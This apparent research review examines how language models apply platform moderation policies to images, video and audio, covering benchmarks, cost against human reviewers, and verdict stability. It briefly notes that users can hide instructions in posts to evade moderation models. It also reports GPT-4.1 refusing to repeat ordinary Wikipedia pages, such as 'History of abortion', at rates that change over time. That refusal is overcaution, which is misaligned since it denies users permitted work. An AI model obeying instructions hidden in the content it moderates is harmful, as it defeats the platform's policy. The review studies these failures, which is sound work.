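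The benchmark's policies are also short and in English. Majumdar and colleagues count about 9,400 words in X's policy and 10,600 in TikTok's, and a model has to find the rules, principles and exceptions in them before it can apply them. A model that follows a one-paragraph rule could still miss an exception in a document that long. The benchmark also doesn't show whether a model would follow a policy written in Arabic or Hindi.

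A rule that software can execute also has to be precise, which makes the labels consistent but excludes much of what moderators argue about, such as whether a picture is suggestive or a joke is satire. With vaguer rules, a verdict that differs from the expected one doesn't prove that the model ignored the policy.

In an example from Majumdar and colleagues, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 were given the same full policy and labelled a crude sexual insult about Christ on Bluesky. Gemma 4 chose "intolerance" because the insult attacked Christian beliefs, while Qwen3.5 chose "rude" because of the language. Both labels have some basis in the policy. Two of the researchers judged which model made the better decision in disagreements like this, and their agreement was only fair (kappa 0.27).

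When Gemma labelled adult content "sexual" and Qwen labelled it "porn", the annotators preferred Gemma's label 89% of the time. Qwen seems to have applied its own, broader definition of pornography instead of the one in Bluesky's policy. A developer can look for this problem by checking whether a model is always stricter, or always more lenient, than moderators when they disagree.

### Adding a rule and removing one

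PSS combines two skills, flagging content that a model would normally allow and allowing content that it would normally flag. *SingGuard* (June 2026) tests them separately. Its benchmark includes 2,000 cases, split into four groups of 500 by the verdict under SingGuard's standard list of harms and the correct verdict under the supplied policy. All the policies include rules that don't apply, as distractors.

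The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B and for SingGuard in the mode where it checks each rule in writing before answering.

| Verdict under the standard list | Correct verdict | Applicable rule in the policy | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | A new one | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe | Unsafe | A new one | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe | Safe | None | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe | Safe | None | 73.8% | 72.2% |
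| Average | | | 64.7% | 74.2% |

Answering "safe" every time would score 50%, and Qwen leaned toward that answer. It missed 62% of the violations when the new rule prohibited something the standard list allows. This is a serious weakness for a platform with unusual rules. If a sports forum added a ban on betting tips to the prompt, for example, most of the tips would stay online.

Among rows with the same correct verdict, Qwen was more accurate when the standard list agreed with that verdict, by 14 points for "unsafe" and 21 points for "safe". These gaps roughly measure how strongly the usual idea of harm affects Qwen's verdict.

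For SingGuard, both gaps are about 19 points. Its developers interpret the higher average as evidence that the model follows the supplied policy instead of relying only on what it learned about harm in training. The gaps suggest more narrowly that SingGuard became much better at flagging content that a new rule covers, while the standard list still affected its verdicts about as much as it affected Qwen's. SingGuard was also slightly worse than Qwen at allowing content after the rule against it was removed. Some of each gap may come from differences in difficulty, though, because the groups contain different items.

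If a model ignores a new ban, prohibited posts stay online, where users may report them. But when it ignores a new permission, the platform keeps removing posts it now allows and may learn of the error only through appeals. A developer therefore needs to test both kinds of change, especially when one edit tightens some rules and relaxes others.

### Training a model to use the policy

PolicyShiftGuard's training relies on "boundary pairs", which show the model the same image under two similar policies, one that forbids the image and one that permits it. An ordinary training set rewards a model for recognising guns, for example, but that isn't enough to classify a boundary pair correctly, because the same gun appears under both policies.

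The effect is visible in the arithmetic of training. Suppose a model looks only at the image and gives "unsafe" the same probability p under both policies. The usual training loss, which is lower for better predictions, adds up to

loss = −ln p − ln(1 − p)

If the model ignores the policy and p is 0.9, the loss is 2.41, because the model is confidently wrong about one of the two cases. The lowest loss it can reach without using the policy is 1.39, at a p of 0.5. If it uses the policy and gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 in both cases, the loss falls to 0.21. Training therefore pushes the model towards reading the policy, since nothing else separates the two cases.

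PolicyShiftGuard's high PSS is good evidence that this works on short policies. But its developers also built the benchmark, and a model trained on similar pairs has an advantage over commercial models that weren't trained on the format. Testing PolicyShiftGuard on policies from real platforms would show whether it can apply rules in general or mainly rules like those in the benchmark.

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) also wanted a model to interpret a policy rather than memorise one. They trained a text-only model with nine billion parameters using a method they call contradictory example training. In seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, its accuracy equalled or exceeded that of the leading models of the time, though it was about 1% of their size.

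SingGuard's developers edit rules by widening them, narrowing them or adding exemptions, then work out the label again. They also vary how a policy is presented, giving it in full, as a single rule, as a list of titles or in different words, so that the model can't rely on the order or names of the rules. Li and colleagues go further and try to ensure that no two training examples have the same list of rules.

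*Shieldstral* varies a question instead of a whole policy. It pairs a harmful text with one question about the harm it contains and another about a related harm it doesn't. For example, a text about a kidnapping should get "no" to a question about physical violence, even though it is plainly unsafe. A version trained only on public datasets had an F1 of 61.1 on text with unfamiliar categories of harm. Adding texts and questions generated this way by a language model raised the F1 to 84.4. The finished model reached 91.3 on the final test, compared with 94.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a reasoning model nearly seven times its size.

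That result didn't carry over to Bluesky. Majumdar and colleagues gave Shieldstral the platform's full policy. It flagged 34.2% of random posts, though only 2.7% were unsafe, and its precision was 0.07. The general-purpose Mistral model they used for comparison flagged 9.7%.

The difference between the tasks may explain much of this. Shieldstral was trained to answer one specific question at a time, not to apply a long policy. Its training instructions for visual safety also called for flagging subtle harms aggressively, which would cause many false alarms on ordinary posts. Asking it a separate question for each of Bluesky's labels would be closer to its training, but the false alarms from those questions would add up.

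Llama Guard 4, which was trained on a fixed list of harms, made fewer mistakes when given Bluesky's policy, but it still missed most of the violations it had missed before. On 1,000 harmless posts from verified organisations, its false alarm rate fell from 15.3% with its own categories to 4.5% with Bluesky's policy. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, the share of unsafe posts it found rose only from 53% to 61%. Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model that Majumdar and colleagues compared it with, found 96%.

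### Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety

NVIDIA's guard model combines a standard list of harms with an optional custom policy. In August 2026, Singh and colleagues recommended using its optional reasoning for audits and policy reviews.

NVIDIA's model card, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), gives an example of a policy changing a verdict. A user asks which dietary supplements could reduce their cholesterol. NVIDIA labels the request unsafe under the default policy but safe under a custom one that forbids instructions about drugs and allows general questions about health and diet. The example prompt also includes an instruction for the model to ignore any policies it has already learned, presumably because its training on the default policy would otherwise influence the answer.

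The card reports results on two custom-policy benchmarks. The model scored between 0.84 and 0.91 without writing out its reasoning on Dynaguardrail, whose areas include finance, tax and attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. Scores varied much more on COSA, which has policies for particular organisations and activities.

| COSA policy | Score without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Game development | 0.72 |
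| Public prosecutor | 0.73 |
| Book publisher | 0.81 |
| Film production | 0.86 |
| Arab language learning | 1.00 |

A game developer or a prosecutor has legitimate reasons to handle violent material, so their policies probably differ more from a standard list of harms than a language school's policy does. That would explain the pattern, though the requests may also differ in difficulty. Turning reasoning on raised the score for game development to 0.83 but lowered the score for film production to 0.73.

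These scores don't measure how often the same request got different verdicts under different policies. A model that ignored the custom policy would still be right wherever the policy agreed with its default. The two benchmarks also cover only conversations with chatbots. According to *Shieldstral*, Nemotron's focus on conversations makes it less effective on images alone, so its custom-policy results may not apply to memes.

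### Is a policy in the prompt enough?

The main appeal of putting the whole policy in the prompt is that a platform can edit it without retraining a model. *Policy-as-Prompt*, which researchers at Spotify published in February 2025, adds that platforms often can't relabel old examples when guidelines change, so a conventional classifier's training data can mix decisions made under different rules.

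Chakrabarti and colleagues also argue that if a model applied written rules literally, a policy team could build a classifier by writing the rules, without machine-learning engineers. Most frontline reviewers on large platforms already work this way. They aren't allowed to use their own discretion, because thousands of people have to reach the same decision, so platforms give them very exact rules to follow.

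*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (July 2026) accepts that a prompt is easy to edit, but argues that putting the policy in a prompt isn't stable enough on its own to provide the guarantees people expect. Users can evade the rules or hide instructions in their posts, and the software around a model can change how the model behaves. The paper recommends that platforms add thorough evaluation and other governance measures. It also warns that the method's apparent ease encourages platforms to adopt it anyway.

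It also argues that chatbots process instructions in layers, and that a model is supposed to follow a moderation instruction only if it is consistent with the layers before it. When a platform uses someone else's model, the provider's rules can therefore override the platform's policy. A new ban is unlikely to conflict with those rules, but a new permission might if it covers material that the provider treats as harmful, although labelling a post "allowed" is different from producing one like it.

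The PolicyShiftBench results support the July paper's conclusion but point to a separate problem. A model that labels every picture of a gun "unsafe" under every policy gives the same answer every time, however the prompt is punctuated, but its PSS is 0. Making verdicts more consistent wouldn't help a platform that has just decided to allow such pictures. A model can also follow policies well on average and still be sensitive to how they are set out. When Li and colleagues changed the order of the rules, DynaGuard's average accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%.

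Neither problem is a reason to go back to retraining a classifier for every policy change. Retraining is slower and has the same weakness, since a classifier trained on last year's labels follows last year's policy. But the results do undermine the claim that editing the prompt is equivalent to changing the rule. With GPT-5.4, more than half of the opposing pairs in PolicyShiftBench had at least one wrong verdict, so a platform that edited its policy without checking the verdicts could easily have kept enforcing much of the old one.

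*Policy-as-Prompt* identifies another drawback of removing the labelled examples. A few mistaken labels matter little in a large dataset because thousands of others are correct, but a prompt has to state every nuance. If the policy team forgets to write down an exception, the model has no examples to learn it from and will probably apply its own idea of harm.

The same paper warns that platforms may start writing the rules that models handle best. For example, a platform may want to ban pictures that glorify violence, but a ban on all visible firearms is easier to enforce. Benchmarks with executable rules could strengthen that tendency, since a model can score well on them without interpreting a word like "glorify".

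A developer can use the logic of PSS to check an edit to the policy. Suppose a platform starts allowing photographs of guns at sporting events. The team collects 50 such photographs, which should change from "unsafe" to "safe", and 50 photographs of guns in other settings, which should stay "unsafe". If only 20 of the first group change, the edit has had 40% of its intended effect. If 15 of the second group also change, the model is applying the exception too broadly. Either failure would barely change overall accuracy on ordinary traffic, because so few posts contain guns.

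*Case as Judge* distinguishes several kinds of policy change that such a check should cover: a new label, a new boundary for an existing label, and a different outcome for the same type of content. The last tests most directly whether a model follows the policy text, because the content stays the same.

When the model gives a wrong verdict, it can be hard to tell whether the policy was unclear or the model did not follow it. *Policy-as-Prompt* recommends recording every change to the prompt, the reason for it and the resulting outputs. Deleting the rule and running the post again, as Li and colleagues did, gives another clue. If the verdict is still "unsafe" when no rule forbids the post, rewriting the rule is unlikely to help, and the platform needs a different model or a human reviewer for that kind of content.

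## How well does it work on video and audio, compared with human reviewers?

A multimodal language model can classify a short video for between half a cent and about four cents, compared with roughly 65 cents for a human reviewer, but it makes more mistakes. It is hard to say how many more because studies differ in how they score people and in how much of the video they give the model.

### How a video becomes model input

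A one-minute video at 30 frames per second contains 1,800 frames, so developers usually send the model only a few of them, with some text. *MetaHarm* (2025), a dataset of YouTube videos, includes labels from GPT-4-Turbo, which received the thumbnail, 14 frames, the title, the uploader's name, the description and a transcript. Some models also accept the video file itself (native video).

| Input | What the model gets | What it can miss |
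|---|---|---|
| Sampled frames | Evenly spaced still pictures | Brief events, movement, sound |
| Native video | The whole file, including sound | The caption, unless the developer adds it |
| Transcript | Spoken words as text | Tone, music, other sounds, misheard words |
| Title and thumbnail | What the uploader chose to show | Anything the uploader left out |

With n evenly spaced frames from a video of T seconds, an event lasting d seconds appears in at least one frame with probability

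d × n / T

as long as the event is shorter than the gap between frames. A hateful symbol shown for two seconds of a one-minute video has a 27% chance of appearing in eight frames and a 53% chance with 16. With 32 it can't be missed.

Giving the model more frames from each video has improved accuracy only slightly. Yang, Zhang and Fu (2026), in *Training-Free and Interpretable Hateful Video Detection via Multi-stage Adversarial Reasoning*, tested Qwen2.5-VL on HateMM, a set of 1,083 English-language videos. Its accuracy was 74.4% with eight frames, 75.8% with 16 and 76.2% with 32. Presumably few of those videos are hateful only because of one brief image that a smaller sample of frames could miss.

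*MetaHarm* cut transcripts off at 3,000 words, which is about 20 minutes of speech at 150 words a minute, so GPT-4-Turbo could judge the rest of a longer video only from its frames.

*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) compared different model inputs for 300 videos served to accounts in France, Italy and Sweden. The prompt defined each of 13 kinds of harm in one sentence. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with the human labels was slight (kappa 0.17) when it received only the caption and transcript. Agreement rose to 0.38 with native video and 0.42 with eight frames plus the caption and transcript. The frame-based input cost about half as much as native video, but its higher agreement may not be due to the frames, because the native-video prompt left out the caption.

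### What a transcript loses

A transcript of "I'm going to kill you" reads the same whether the speaker is joking with a friend or threatening a stranger. *Beyond Content* (2026) presents a dataset of more than 30,000 audio clips in seven categories of toxicity, with labels for whether the toxicity comes from the words or from the delivery, such as the emotion, intonation or speed. Information about delivery significantly improved a detector trained on the clips. The same labels would suit a test of zero-shot prompts, since a model that relies on the words alone should miss the clips that are toxic only in delivery.

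TikTok used its own traffic to compare a model that received a transcript with versions that received the sound itself (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*). The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve. Random scores would get about 0.12 on sexual content and 0.08 on violence.

| Input | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.447 | 0.559 |
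| Sound, main model frozen | 0.488 | 0.562 |
| Sound, whole model adapted | 0.554 | 0.580 |

Sound helped much more with sexual content, where a lot can depend on how someone speaks. More than half of that gain came from adapting the whole model rather than replacing the transcript with audio, so a developer who only sends audio to an existing model is unlikely to get the full gain.

Better speech recognition didn't guarantee better moderation. With the same training budget, a version trained mostly to transcribe made fewer transcription errors across 18 languages than one trained more on understanding sounds (20.3% against 29.9%). But it scored lower on sexual content (0.459 against 0.565).

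### The Zefr study

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) provides the most direct comparison with professional reviewers. It comes from researchers at Zefr, a company that sells brand-safety services, which keep advertisements away from content advertisers want to avoid. They tested six models on 1,500 videos, 500 in each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. The prompts joined yes/no questions with "or", so one match was enough to flag a video, and false alarms from separate questions could add up.

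The best models reached an F1 of 0.91, and the human reviewers 0.98. Labelling the whole set cost $974 with people and $28 to $56 with the best models. The Register's *Humans make better content cops than AI, but cost 40x more* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini models did best overall and that compact models did about as well as larger ones. GPT-4o was much weaker on videos about death, injury and conflict, finding only 64% of them. All six models tested are now old.

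The human score is probably too high, because Zefr measured it by having senior staff check labels the reviewers had already assigned. A checker who sees a label first is more likely to accept it, which would raise the reviewers' score but not the models'.

Saffari and Pierri had two native speakers per country label each video independently, and the two agreed on only 80.3% of videos (kappa 0.54). These annotators were graduate students rather than professionals, and TikTok's rules on harassment or misleading content leave more room for disagreement than the question of whether a video shows alcohol. Still, the result suggests that 0.98 is a poor estimate of how well people apply difficult rules.

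Gemini classified 290 videos, 100 of which the annotators judged harmful after settling their disagreements. It found 52 of the harmful videos and wrongly flagged 24 others, so its accuracy was 75%. Labelling every video harmless would have been 66% accurate. Gemini was worse at naming the rule a video broke, and chose the same main category as the annotators for only 15 of the 52 harmful videos it found.

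A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which human annotators agree with each other, although Saffari and Pierri treat their annotators' agreement as a ceiling. If two people each make independent mistakes on 10% of videos, they agree on 82%, but a model could still match the corrected labels on every video.

### Ambiguous words and other languages

Every model in the Zefr study flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. The researchers attributed this to the models' association of "addiction" with drugs and their poor comprehension of Japanese. They also found that the models generally did worse on content that wasn't in English.

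In the TikTok audit, Gemini's agreement with the human labels was highest for the Italian accounts (0.46) and lowest for the French ones (0.29), but the French annotators also agreed least with each other. Part of the apparent language problem may therefore come from videos that are hard for anyone to judge.

Yang and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between English and Chinese videos, using the same kind of simple English prompt for both. MoRE, in the last row, is a conventional classifier trained on labelled videos. All figures are percentages.

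| Model | English recall | English precision | Chinese recall | Chinese precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 32.4 | 59.8 |
| Llama 4 | 91.2 | 57.8 | 27.9 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.9 | 55.9 | 44.6 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.5 | 51.6 | 60.9 | 51.3 |
| MoRE | 73.5 | 80.0 | 31.7 | 57.1 |

On English videos, the general-purpose models caught nearly all the hateful videos but raised many false alarms. The published scores imply that GPT-5 mini flagged about half of the harmless videos. On a platform where 1% of videos are hateful, only about 2% of the videos it flagged would be hateful.

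The same models missed much of the hate in Chinese videos. Language can't be the whole reason, because MoRE, which was trained on Chinese examples, missed just as much. The Chinese labels also group merely offensive videos with hateful ones, so a model that applies a narrow definition of hate would leave many of the offensive videos unflagged.

Yang and colleagues developed a procedure called MARS to reduce false alarms. The model first describes the video neutrally, then makes the best case that it is hateful, then the best case that it isn't, and finally weighs the two. Models flag fewer videos with MARS, so it helps only models that flag too many. On English videos, it raised Llama 4's precision from 57.8% to 68.6% and its accuracy from 69.8% to 78.4%, while recall fell by about 10 points. On Chinese videos, where Llama 4 was already missing most of the hateful ones, recall fell from 27.9%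 to 18.9%.

Another training-free method also identifies when hate occurs in a video. Sun, Jiao and Fu (2026), in *Towards Training-free Multimodal Hate Localisation with Large Language Models*, split each video into images, speech, on-screen text, music and overall context, and used a series of prompts to score every frame. Their system did much better than earlier training-free methods on HateMM and on MultiHateClip, the source of the Chinese videos. Frame scores could save a reviewer from watching a long video to find a few hateful seconds.

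### Newer models still lack context

In *HarmVideoBench*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in June 2026, using 12 frames and a transcript per video. Each of the 1,379 videos comes with three multiple-choice questions: one about what can be seen or heard, one about the clip's message, and one that requires outside knowledge, such as the history behind a gesture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

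| | Visible or audible evidence | Message of the clip | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 97.5 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 84.6 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.4 | 83.4 | 63.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.7 | 82.9 | 63.2 |

The models came close to people at recognising what a clip contains but fell about 30 points behind when the meaning depended on outside knowledge. Some of that gap exists because the researchers kept only questions on which annotators agreed, which raises the human score, and because the people who took the test already knew the benchmark's policy. All the videos are harmful, so the test can't measure false alarms.

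Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, to decide when a question needs outside context and to retrieve it. Its average score rose from 61.7% to 84.4%, above every commercial model in the test. Ordinary training on the benchmark alone raised it to 80.5%, so retrieval and the accompanying rules account for at most about four points. A zero-shot prompt could supply context more simply, for instance by listing local slurs and coded gestures.

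### Rewriting the policy and adding examples

*Optimizing GPT for Video Understanding* (2025) tested GPT-4o on TikTok videos without further training, one category at a time. The categories cover content that TikTok keeps out of its main feed, including sexually suggestive scenes, shocking or graphic material, tricks to attract engagement and unoriginal content. The model missed fewer violations when complicated policies were simplified. Splitting a category into several questions and combining the answers worked better than using a single prompt.

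On Bluesky, by contrast, longer rules helped because the models there had been flagging too much. GPT-4o may have been flagging too little, and a simplified policy could help with that because it has fewer conditions to meet and so covers more videos. Rewording a policy can't help when the model lacks the evidence it needs. A copied video may look exactly like the original, so a model that receives only one of them can't tell whether it is the copy.

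Labelled examples have the same limitation, because they are useful only if the input shows why the label applies. In one few-shot prompt that Bonagiri and colleagues used for YouTube thumbnails, the example captions describe a man talking into a microphone and three women at a table of food, both labelled "harmful", and a man standing in a parking area, labelled "harmless". Nothing in these captions explains the labels. The harm may have been in the title or the video, and a model learning from the captions could pick up an irrelevant pattern.

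### When is human review worth the money?

A company can save money by having people check only the verdicts most likely to be wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tried this on Zefr's 1,500 videos, which cover 12 languages. The models were right about 80% to 90% of the time. They could also answer that the evidence was inconclusive, which sends the video to a senior reviewer, or that the definition didn't settle the case, which alerts the policy team. A small second model, trained on labelled videos, used these answers and the first models' token probabilities and stated confidence to predict which verdicts were wrong.

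On about 300 test videos, GPT-4o mini made 45 mistakes. The system sent 80 of its verdicts to human reviewers, and the researchers calculated a cost of $22, compared with $42 for accepting every verdict without review. But their formula double-counts the benefit of catching a mistake, because it leaves caught mistakes out of the total and then also subtracts their full cost.

The published figures imply that review caught about 36 of the 45 mistakes. The study prices a mistake at about 1.6 reviews and assumes that reviewers are always right. In units of one review, the costs are then

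trusting every verdict: 45 × 1.56 ≈ 70

reviewing 80 verdicts: 80 + 9 × 1.56 ≈ 94

At that price, review cost more than it saved. It would save money if a mistake cost more than about 2.2 times as much as a review (80 divided by 36). Zefr based its price for a mistake on the business it expects to lose when clients notice errors. A platform would presumably put a far higher cost on leaving up a video that encourages self-harm.

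Models are also too expensive to run on everything. Saffari and Pierri spent about $50 on roughly 10,500 verdicts, or half a cent each. At that rate, checking 100 million videos a day would cost $500,000 a day. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) therefore uses a small, cheap model to discard low-risk videos and sends only the rest to a multimodal language model. If the small model discards a harmful video by mistake, the larger one can't correct the error because it never receives the video.

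### What platforms report

*UNIVID* (2026) describes a specialised model that reduced missed violations by 42.7% and wrongful flags by 37.0% when a video platform deployed it. Its developers also built a test that splits a reference description of each video into events and counts how many appear in the model's description. The test scores harmful and harmless videos separately, so it can reveal when a model describes ordinary scenes well but leaves out the violation.

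Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta is moving work from outside moderators to systems built on large language models. The same month, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reported that in early tests, its AI caught more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Zefr found the opposite. Meta doesn't give the number of posts, the error rates or the share that were videos, so outsiders can't tell whether the results differ because of the models, the task or the human reviewers.

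TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. Automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review, and TikTok puts the precision of their decisions at 97.6%. If that figure applies to removals, about 2.5 million of the automated removals were wrong. Drecksler (2026) reports in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* that the automated share of removals was 94.1% in the first half of 2026, while the number of human moderators for the region had fallen from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738. These automated systems aren't necessarily language models.

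A system with high precision can also miss many violations. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, reviewed 1,400 decisions by TikTok, YouTube and other platforms to leave up content that users had reported as hate speech. Euronews (2026) reports that it overturned 70% of them. People dispute the decisions they think are wrong, so this doesn't mean that platforms miss 70% of hate speech. To estimate that share, a platform would have to give independent reviewers a random sample of the videos it left online.

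## How stable are the verdicts, and how should a prompt be tested?

The same meme can get a different verdict when someone reruns the prompt, rewords the instructions, changes the language or switches to a new version of the model. In a test, a difference in results between two prompts therefore means little if two runs of the same prompt differ at least as much.

### Running the same prompt again

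Software often picks each token at random according to its probability. If a model gives "hateful" a probability of 60% for a meme, two runs disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). At 95%, they disagree only 9.5% of the time, so borderline items cause most of the instability.

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, found this pattern in refusals rather than labels. They asked GPT-4.1 to repeat the text of Wikipedia pages, making the request 100 times for each page. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it hadn't refused that page in earlier rounds.

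Many researchers set the temperature to 0, so that the software always takes the most probable token. Majumdar and colleagues did this to get deterministic results on Bluesky posts, but a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee determinism. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B at temperature 0, alone and in four kinds of batch. Three of the batches gave the same output as the prompt alone, but in a batch of eight identical prompts, the output was different from the 58th token onwards. A test of one prompt can't measure how often this happens.

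*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains the cause. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order matters because computers round intermediate results. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and so does adding another 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A difference this small changes the output only when the top two tokens are almost equally likely. A long chain of reasoning has hundreds of places where this can happen, compared with one in a one-word label.

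On text, *"You" Is Not Toxic* had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 60,668 news comments twice. The label changed for 2.4% of them, about 1,460 comments. Haiku flagged 22% of all comments, so if the changes went equally in both directions, a second run would clear about one in 18 flagged comments. For someone whose comment a platform has removed, that rate matters more than the overall 2.4%.

*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* compared single answers with a majority vote over several answers, using advertisements that each had text and a thumbnail image. With the expert-written policy, voting raised F1 in three of four categories and lowered it slightly in the fourth. The largest change was for offensive advertisements, where F1 rose from 0.893 to 0.964. However, all ten published scores in that category are multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the test had only 28 advertisements and that voting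 changed the result for two.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs helps least when the model's answers vary most. If a model answers "hateful" in 60% of runs, a majority of five runs gives that answer 68% of the time. If it answers "hateful" in 95% of runs, the majority does so 99.9% of the time, but a single run was already fairly reliable.

### Rewording and reordering the instructions

The clearest measurements of wording effects cover text only. Li and colleagues found that changing the order of the rules lowered one guard model's accuracy by 7.5 points. *State of What Art?* (2024) tested 16 models of the time on general language tasks, with many paraphrases of each instruction. For most tasks, the top three models under the original wording weren't the top three on average across the paraphrases. A comparison that uses a single prompt may therefore partly measure how well that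 prompt suits each model.

The closest multimodal figure comes from Majumdar and colleagues, who found that 95% to 96% of verdicts stayed the same across four versions of Bluesky's policy, but those versions differed in content as well as wording.

A developer can measure the effect of wording alone by writing ten prompts that a policy team would consider equivalent, reordering the criteria, swapping the labels or replacing ordinary words with synonyms. Running them all on the same memes shows how much the scores vary and what share of the verdicts change. Both measures are needed because if a new wording corrects 20 verdicts out of 500 and spoils 20 others, accuracy stays the same although 8% of the verdicts have changed.

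*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) recommends reporting the whole distribution of scores across prompts, including its quantiles. Measuring this distribution directly for 100 wordings and 500 memes would require 50,000 verdicts. The paper's method estimates it from a small fraction of the verdicts, such as under 5% (fewer than 2,500 here).

### Language and culture

The language of the instructions has had a large effect on some multimodal models. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested models on memes from six language communities, with instructions in English and in the memes' own language. The table gives the results for Arabic memes. Newer models have since replaced those in the table. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless memes that the model flagged.

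| Model | F1, English prompt | F1, Arabic prompt | False alarms, English prompt | False alarms, Arabic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.756 | 0.765 | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.655 | 0.316 | 22% | 57% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.651 | 0.557 | 8% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.539 | 0.481 | 20% | 31% |

The researchers think Arabic instructions made GPT-4o mini react to sensitive words even when the meme was harmless or sarcastic. Adding one example per label to the Arabic prompt cut the model's false-alarm rate to 10% but raised the share of hateful memes it missed from 7% to 36%.

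The English memes provide an unintended check on the study's precision, because their "English" and "native" prompts are the same and should produce matching error rates. But the published false alarm rate for GPT-4o mini is 45% in one column and 29% in the other. Separate runs or a reporting error could explain this. The 35-point change on Arabic memes is much larger than this 16-point gap, but some of the smaller language effects may not be real. GPT-4o mini's error rates for German are consistent with a test of 19 memes, eight of them harmless. If so, the rise in its false alarms from 75% to 88% with the German prompt came from one more misclassified meme.

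Translating captions into English first worsened every model's scores. In one Arabic meme, a person complains during a lovers' quarrel with a phrase that means roughly "you've put me off dating". The literal translation is "You made me hate girls", which looks like hatred of women. Missing context of this kind may also explain some of the errors on non-English videos.

People in different countries also disagree about the same meme. Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, translated 300 English memes into four other languages and had at least five people in each of five countries label every one. On average, the majority labels of two countries agreed for 74% of the memes, while those of the United States and India agreed for 67%. Culture accounts for only part of this disagreement, because two random groups drawn from all five countries agreed on 79%. Nationality therefore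 added about five points of disagreement on average, and 12 between the United States and India.

One meme joked about being just in time for New Year in Cologne. Only the German annotators considered it hate speech, presumably because they remembered the many sexual offences reported there on New Year's Eve 2015 and the dispute about refugees that followed.

The five models in the study agreed most with the American labels in 42 of 50 combinations of model, language and input, even when the memes were in another language. A model that reproduced the American labels perfectly would score only 67% against the Indian ones. Improving the prompt can't settle whose judgement a policy represents, so a platform with users in both countries has to decide that itself.

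### Changes of model version

A new version of a model can improve one kind of verdict and worsen another. With Bhaskar and colleagues' prompts, GPT-5 mini scored four points higher than GPT-4.1 mini on Hateful Memes but two points lower on FBHM, their set of memes that use rhetorical tricks.

Behaviour can also change while the model's name stays the same. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, Dai and colleagues saw GPT-4.1's refusal rate when asked to repeat pages on one topic about Israel rise from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. Each topic had about ten pages, so the change amounts to roughly four pages. The system also requested each page only once per round, and a single request can miss a refusal that occurs in three quarters of runs, as with the page on anti-abortion movements. These results cover only text and refusals.

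The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that scores from Google's Perspective API, a widely used classifier of toxic text, drifted enough to change the ranking of the models researchers were using it to assess. Google is closing the service at the end of 2026.

Old versions may also become unavailable. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which studied fairness rather than harmful content, audited four models and found that only one was still available under the same name at the second test. A developer who wants to compare versions later has to save the old model's verdicts before it is withdrawn.

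### Disputed labels

All these scores depend on labels that reasonable people dispute. *Digital Guardians* (2025) had four people who knew the guidelines relabel 91 German reader comments. Each changed between 16 and 26 labels, but they unanimously rejected the original label for only five comments. Each also marked between 18 and 45 comments as impossible to judge properly without more context.

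Such disagreements don't have to come from carelessness. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied a text dataset in which annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. On posts at the boundary between "hate" and "offensive", the highlights of annotators who chose different labels overlapped about as much (0.59 on average, where 1 means identical) as those of annotators who chose the same label (0.57). The annotators who disagreed evidently noticed the same things but drew the line between the two labels in different places.

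A high rate of agreement can hide these disputes when hateful items are rare. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of AI-generated images with human-like animals and other characters, the first two annotators agreed on 96.0% of the labels. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.562. These figures imply that about 5% of the labels were "hateful", so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree on about 91% of the images. A third annotator settled the disputed cases and labelled two thirds of them hateful. This implies that the first two annotators had disagreed about roughly half of the images finally labelled hateful.

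### Rude or intolerant?

Many disputes are about the difference between uncivil and intolerant speech. Uncivil speech is rude in form, as in "that referee is a blind idiot". Intolerant speech attacks people or denies them equal rights because of their group, and it can be polite, as in "they are charming neighbours, but people of that religion shouldn't vote".

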